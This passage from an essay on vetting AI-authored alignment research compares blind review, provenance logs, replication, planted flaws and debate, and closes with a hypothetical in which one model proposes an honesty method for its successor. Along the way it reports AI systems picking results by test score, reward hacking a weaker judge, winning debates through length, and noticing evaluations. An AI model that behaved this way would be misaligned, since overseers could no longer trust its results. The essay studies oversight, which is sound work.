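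Experiments with larger models can reduce this uncertainty, but they can't remove it for systems that don't exist yet. Somebody has to judge whether the next system will resemble the ones already tested. That judgement is conceptual research by Carlsmith's definition, even though the question has a factual answer, because the developer may have to decide before learning the answer. A laboratory that ignored authorship when comparing the scores would still have reason to ask who wrote the argument for relying on them.

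### If an AI system also chooses the measure

People chose the main benchmarks in these experiments. Before accepting one, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model. They checked that the official answers were right, and that when a model seemed to fail, it was showing the fault being tested and hadn't just misunderstood the question. In the first version of their report, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they refer instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The new wording is more accurate, because people had selected the benchmarks and AI models graded some of the answers.

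AI systems may soon do more of this work. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically build a test for a newly discovered fault from a few examples. This could be very useful, since AI researchers can't work on improving a score until there is a test that produces one. Cotton-Barratt likewise expects cheap automated experiments to make it more important to specify what they should measure.

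But an experiment is a check on its author partly because somebody else decided what would count as success. Suppose that a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test, and that its author can pick from 20 independent tests after seeing the results. The chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The author could then report a genuine pass on a reasonable-looking test. A laboratory can prevent this by fixing the test before the method runs, much as Chen and colleagues fixed each mini-paper. A test that is wrong from the start is harder to deal with. Bowkis and colleagues warn that every later project that uses a flawed measure inherits the flaw. An AI system may also overlook the same faults when it designs a test as when it designs a method.

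A reviewer who receives both the method and the measure from one AI system therefore can't rely on the score alone. She first has to judge the measure, mostly by reading it and thinking about it. On the middle view, the measure's origin should matter most at this step.

She can sometimes test the measure as well. One of Carlsmith's examples of normal science is a study of whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Similarly, a laboratory could train some models to lie and others to be honest, then see whether a proposed honesty test tells them apart. A test that flagged nine in ten of the lying models and none of the honest ones would deserve some confidence, whoever designed it. Someone would still have to judge whether models deliberately trained to lie resemble one that learned to lie on its own.

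## Which checks are available, and what each one can catch

A laboratory has other checks besides trying its tests on models trained to lie. Each catches some errors and misses others, and some work only if the organisers know where the proposal came from.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Must anyone know the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review, then disclosure | Visible flaws, and verdicts that change with the name | Flaws that no reader notices | Only for disclosure |
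| Provenance record | Discarded attempts, unreported changes to data | Choices that left no trace | Yes |
| Replication by a separate team | Lucky results, bugs, missing instructions | A faulty measure that both teams use | Only to keep the team independent |
| Tests the author has not seen | Methods that work only on familiar tests | Faults that the new tests don't cover | Yes, to know what it has seen |
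| Outside evaluator | Errors that the laboratory's staff overlook or prefer to overlook | Whatever the laboratory withholds | Yes, to choose suitable tests |
| Reviewer from another model family | Errors peculiar to the author's family | Errors that most models share | Yes, to choose the reviewer |
| Planted flaws | Reviewers who miss known kinds of flaw | Kinds of flaw that nobody planted | Only to interpret the result |
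| Critique or debate | Faults that a judge can confirm once someone points them out | Faults that the critic misses or the judge can't check | Only to choose the critic |

### Blind review, then disclosure

Reviewers first read a proposal without its author's name. They write down their objections and how likely they think the method is to work, and they can't change this record later. An organiser then tells them who or what wrote the proposal, how many drafts there were and how this one was chosen. They may revise their estimate, but they have to explain why.

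The order matters because a reviewer can't forget a name once she knows it. Comparing her two estimates also shows how learning the name changed her assessment. If she lowers her estimate because the proposal was the best of 150 attempts, others can examine that reason. If her only reason is that a machine wrote it, the organiser can ask what she expects to be wrong with it.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure, but disclosed a flaw instead of an author. They reconstructed experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and had a model plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. Human reviewers with graduate training compared the two versions without knowing which was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real. The reviewers doubted or rejected 44 of the 210 flaws, so they didn't simply accept what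 the organisers told them. The sample deliberately included many of the hardest cases.

Model reviewers also need to see each pair of proposals in both orders, because the order can sway them. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the original plan about 66 per cent of the time, but chose it in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had judges compare research proposals blind and in both orders.

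Neither precaution helps with a flaw that no reader notices, and hiding the name doesn't stop a model from recognising its own writing.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lists the exact model, its prompts, the code and data, every attempt including failures, and the rule for choosing among them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much such records help, using two open-source AI systems that take a machine-learning project from first idea to finished paper.

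In one of their experiments, they took five candidate results from each of 20 projects and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. One system, The AI Scientist v2, never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Choosing by test score makes a method look better than it is, because test data should provide an independent final check. Someone who reads only about the winning candidate in the finished paper can't tell that this has happened.

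Luo and colleagues then had an AI auditor look for four kinds of problem, using 200 projects for each, half of which had the problem. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, little better than chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Given its error rates, a clean verdict would lower a 50 per cent chance of a problem to 49 per cent if based on the paper alone, and to 24 per cent if based on the paper, logs and code.

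The team had planted some of the problems and edited the logs to match, so natural problems may be harder to find. Checking a log also can't catch a choice that was never recorded in it. But the code showed some things that the papers left out, including that one system had tested its method on only part of the data. Such a record would also be useful for checking human authors' work, although people rarely write down every idea they abandon.

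### Repeating the work and testing it afresh

Replication removes much of the advantage an author gains from making many attempts. Suppose an author tries 150 useless methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. About seven or eight will probably pass, and the author can submit one of them. If a separate team runs that method again with new random seeds, the method has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The number of earlier attempts doesn't affect this chance, because nobody selected the new result.

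A team that writes its own code from the description can also find bugs in the original code and steps that the author forgot to describe. But if both teams use the same faulty measure, they will get the same misleading answer. The second team is also less independent if it has the author's model write the code.

Tests that the author has not seen can reveal a method that works only on the tests it was designed to pass. The organisers need to know what the author has seen, which for a model includes its training data. A benchmark that was online before the model was trained may be in that data, even if the prompt didn't mention it. A test also no longer counts as unseen once the author learns the score and tries again.

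The people who run these checks may share the laboratory's assumptions and its interest in releasing a model on time. An outside evaluator, which the laboratory doesn't control, can choose different tests and publish unwelcome results. It needs access to the model, enough time and the provenance record, and it can find less if the laboratory restricts any of these. An outside evaluator can still have trouble with measurement, as Apollo Research did when Claude Opus 4.6 kept remarking on being tested.

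### Planting flaws to measure the reviewers

Leike proposed planting flaws as a way to measure AI assistants, but the same method can also show how good a laboratory's reviewers are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing a statement and others by deleting one. The best of the 11 AI set-ups on his leaderboard, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of them, while the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30.

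All the systems together caught 93 errors, whereas running the same model three times uncovered no additional ones. This is a good argument for a panel of different models, but some of their blind spots overlap. All 11 set-ups missed the same seven errors, and the expected number would have been far below one if they had missed errors independently. *Priced Guidance* (2026) used a GPT-5.5 judge for research ideas from other models. A judge from a different model avoids marking its own work but may still share the author's mistakes.

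All seven missed errors were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. A whole panel may therefore miss an inconvenient experiment that an author leaves out, and a record of every attempt would be a better check.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. A person would have to check about 50 comments per paper to find out.

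Ebadian and colleagues tested whether models could identify why a small change damages an experiment. The typical edit altered about 2 per cent of a plan. Claude Opus 5 compared each original plan with its edited version twice, once in each order, and chose the original both times in 78 per cent of 1,858 pairs. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The team had removed pairs that were easy for several models, so the models might do better on ordinary flaws. But reviewers rarely have a sound version to compare with a flawed one. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it gave the original a higher score in only about 69 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

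The models often noticed the issue but excused it because the plan disclosed it or followed common practice. They did better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into papers, describes a similar 2023 finding by Liu and Shah. Models were poor at finding flaws when reviewing a whole paper, but improved when prompted to look for errors.

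A laboratory can also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted flaws and find k real ones, then

estimated real flaws missed = k × (1 − c) ÷ c

Reviewers who find eight real flaws and 80 per cent of the planted ones have probably missed about two real flaws, or about 19 if they caught only 30 per cent of the planted ones. This estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. That assumption fails if the author has learned to satisfy these reviewers, so it matters who wrote the proposal. Litvak suggests a similar correction for each type of error, but notes that it fails for types that no system catches.

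A forum post proposed testing AI safety researchers by giving them faulty research and seeing whether they noticed. Its author hasn't run the experiment and thinks it needs a different design.

### Critique and debate

In critique, a second model looks for faults in an answer, and a judge reads the answer and the criticism. In debate, the author can reply, and the exchange may continue for several rounds. The judge may be a person or a weaker model.

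*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A strong model wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree with the solution and argued for its choice, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the first model also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. The team scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

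| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes of the changes depend on the instructions.

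Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's own summary, gives an example in which a program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic raised the case n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5, the judge worked through it and rejected the program.

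In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 31 per cent when it had one. In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0, and the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that wasn't in the code.

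Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough, and it takes less compute. The explanation for when debate helps is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The critic was also a copy of the author, so a laboratory worried about shared blind spots would want to try a different model as the critic.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model to win these debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that training makes the judge's weaknesses more important. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising after the answers started getting worse, so training was selecting for answers that exploited the weaker model's mistakes.

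With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the team trained on the correct answers. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated objection.

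### When a little fact-checking makes the judge worse

A judge can also check some facts for itself, but a small experiment described on an online forum shows that this can backfire. The experimenter had a model invent three worlds and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description of a world. One then argued for the right answer to a question and the other for a wrong one, making three statements each. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller one.

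| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong side won, larger judge | Wrong side won, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. In a further 39 debates where the larger judge could ask 20 questions, the wrong side never won.

Sometimes the judge checked a claim that was broadly true, and the fact-checker marked it false because the text didn't mention one detail. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side and then trusted that side too much. The first problem comes partly from the fact-checker's design, but the second could easily affect a person who checks two citations in a long proposal and finds them accurate.

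*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people can also be misled by their own research. The 106 participants answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw answers from GPT-4, now an old model, and researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half also received GPT-4's advice on what to look up, but it didn't help them overall. So knowing that an author is usually right can make a reviewer too trusting, which is another reason to record a blind verdict first.

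### Why this may not carry over to research proposals

Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because they could check who was right, and they don't know whether the same method works for research proposals. They recommend that anyone using debate first measure whether the critic is better than the judge on a sample with known answers, but few alignment proposals have known answers.

A single counterexample shows that a program is wrong, but a judge has nothing equally definite to check when a critic says that an experiment's results on a small model may not hold for a stronger one. Smaller questions, such as whether the experiment has a suitable control, are easier to check but may not settle whether the results hold for the stronger model.

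A valid criticism of the reasoning may not settle whether the conclusion is true. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. Conversely, every written step in a research proposal can be reasonable even though the author has left out something important.

Ebadian and colleagues add that some design choices can't be settled without carrying out both versions and comparing the results. Critique may therefore be most useful for finding faults that people can confirm and for deciding which experiments to run.

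### What Bowkis and colleagues suggest

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on research that people have finished but the model couldn't have learned about in training. For example, an agent could receive the notes and code from halfway through a project and try to continue it. Non-experts could also try to solve the problem with AI help, using different ways of reviewing the work. The organisers would then compare their conclusions with the known result.

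Comparing fuzzy judgements with a known result would be a firmer test than comparing them with another reviewer's opinion, provided that the result is right. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares models' ideas with papers that appeared after their training, cautions that a match shows that a model agrees with researchers' choices, not necessarily that its idea is good. The best test cases would be questions that later experiments have settled, though even these would concern systems that already exist.

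Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification". An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a separate agent would use only those to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The condensed version would score higher if the predictions were more accurate. People could then examine a few studies closely instead of skimming thousands. But the score only measures how faithful the new studies are to the original papers, so studies that repeat a mistake the originals share would still score well. People would still have to check whether the conclusions are true.

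They also propose developing oversight methods that model how evidence depends on shared assumptions, and testing how well agents predict events that tend to occur together. Knowing which assumptions are shared would also help researchers decide what to test, though only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. In the earlier example of ten reassuring papers, if testing cut the chance that the shared assumption was false from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance of scheming would fall from 9 to about 1 per cent.

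To learn which errors go unnoticed, one team could have an agent hide errors across a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would extend the practice of planting flaws from single proposals to all the evidence behind a safety assessment.

### A proposal about the author's successor

Suppose Model A, a laboratory's current system, proposes a training method to make its successor, Model B, less deceptive. The method rewards a model for keeping its original answer under pressure. Model A reports that on small models this closed 80 per cent of the gap on two honesty benchmarks. This result and those that follow are invented.

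Reviewers who don't know the author notice that the method would also reward a model for repeating a lie, so they add a step that checks the first answer. Who wrote the proposal doesn't matter here, because the objection and the fix would be the same for a human author. The revised method is worth testing on small models, but the review doesn't justify any conclusion about Model B.

The organisers then disclose that Model A wrote the proposal, and the record shows that it was chosen from 150 attempts because it scored highest on the two benchmarks. The reviewers lower their estimate of how well it will work, as they would if a person had made 150 attempts. But Model A's relation to Model B is a separate reason to check more, so they decide that no copy of Model A should write the replication code or the new tests.

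A separate team writes its own code and runs the revised method with new random seeds, and the method closes 55 per cent of the gap. This result justifies believing that the method improves these scores on small models. The 150 attempts and the author's identity no longer matter to that estimate.

The team next writes tests that Model A can't have seen. The method closes half the gap in short conversations but makes no difference when a model has to report its failures after a long coding task. The laboratory can therefore use the method against lies told under pressure in short conversations, but must drop the claim that it reduces deception in general. Who wrote the proposal affected how carefully the team kept the tests away from Model A, but the failure on the coding task means the same thing whoever wrote it.

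A critic from another model family suggests that the trained models have learned to recognise tests that apply pressure. The team rewrites the tests to look like ordinary requests, and the improvement falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The team has now confirmed the objection itself, so nobody has to trust the critic.

Model A also argues that Model B will respond to the method as the small models did. The laboratory has tested its reviewers by planting flaws, and they caught nine in ten mistakes in experimental design but only three in ten in arguments of this kind. The reviewers found no fault in Model A's argument, but this is weak evidence that it is sound, and weaker still if Model A's training rewarded it for convincing similar reviewers. Because the argument came from Model A, the laboratory checks it further by training two early versions of Model B, one with the method and one without.

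An outside evaluator tests both versions and finds that the one trained with the method lies less but also says more often that it may be in a test. The laboratory could justifiably keep studying the method on early versions of Model B, but it couldn't conclude that Model B is honest, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. In the overall safety assessment, the measured reduction in lying should count as much as it would if a person had invented the method. Model A's opinion that the remaining deception is harmless should count for very little until people have separate reasons to trust Model A on that question.
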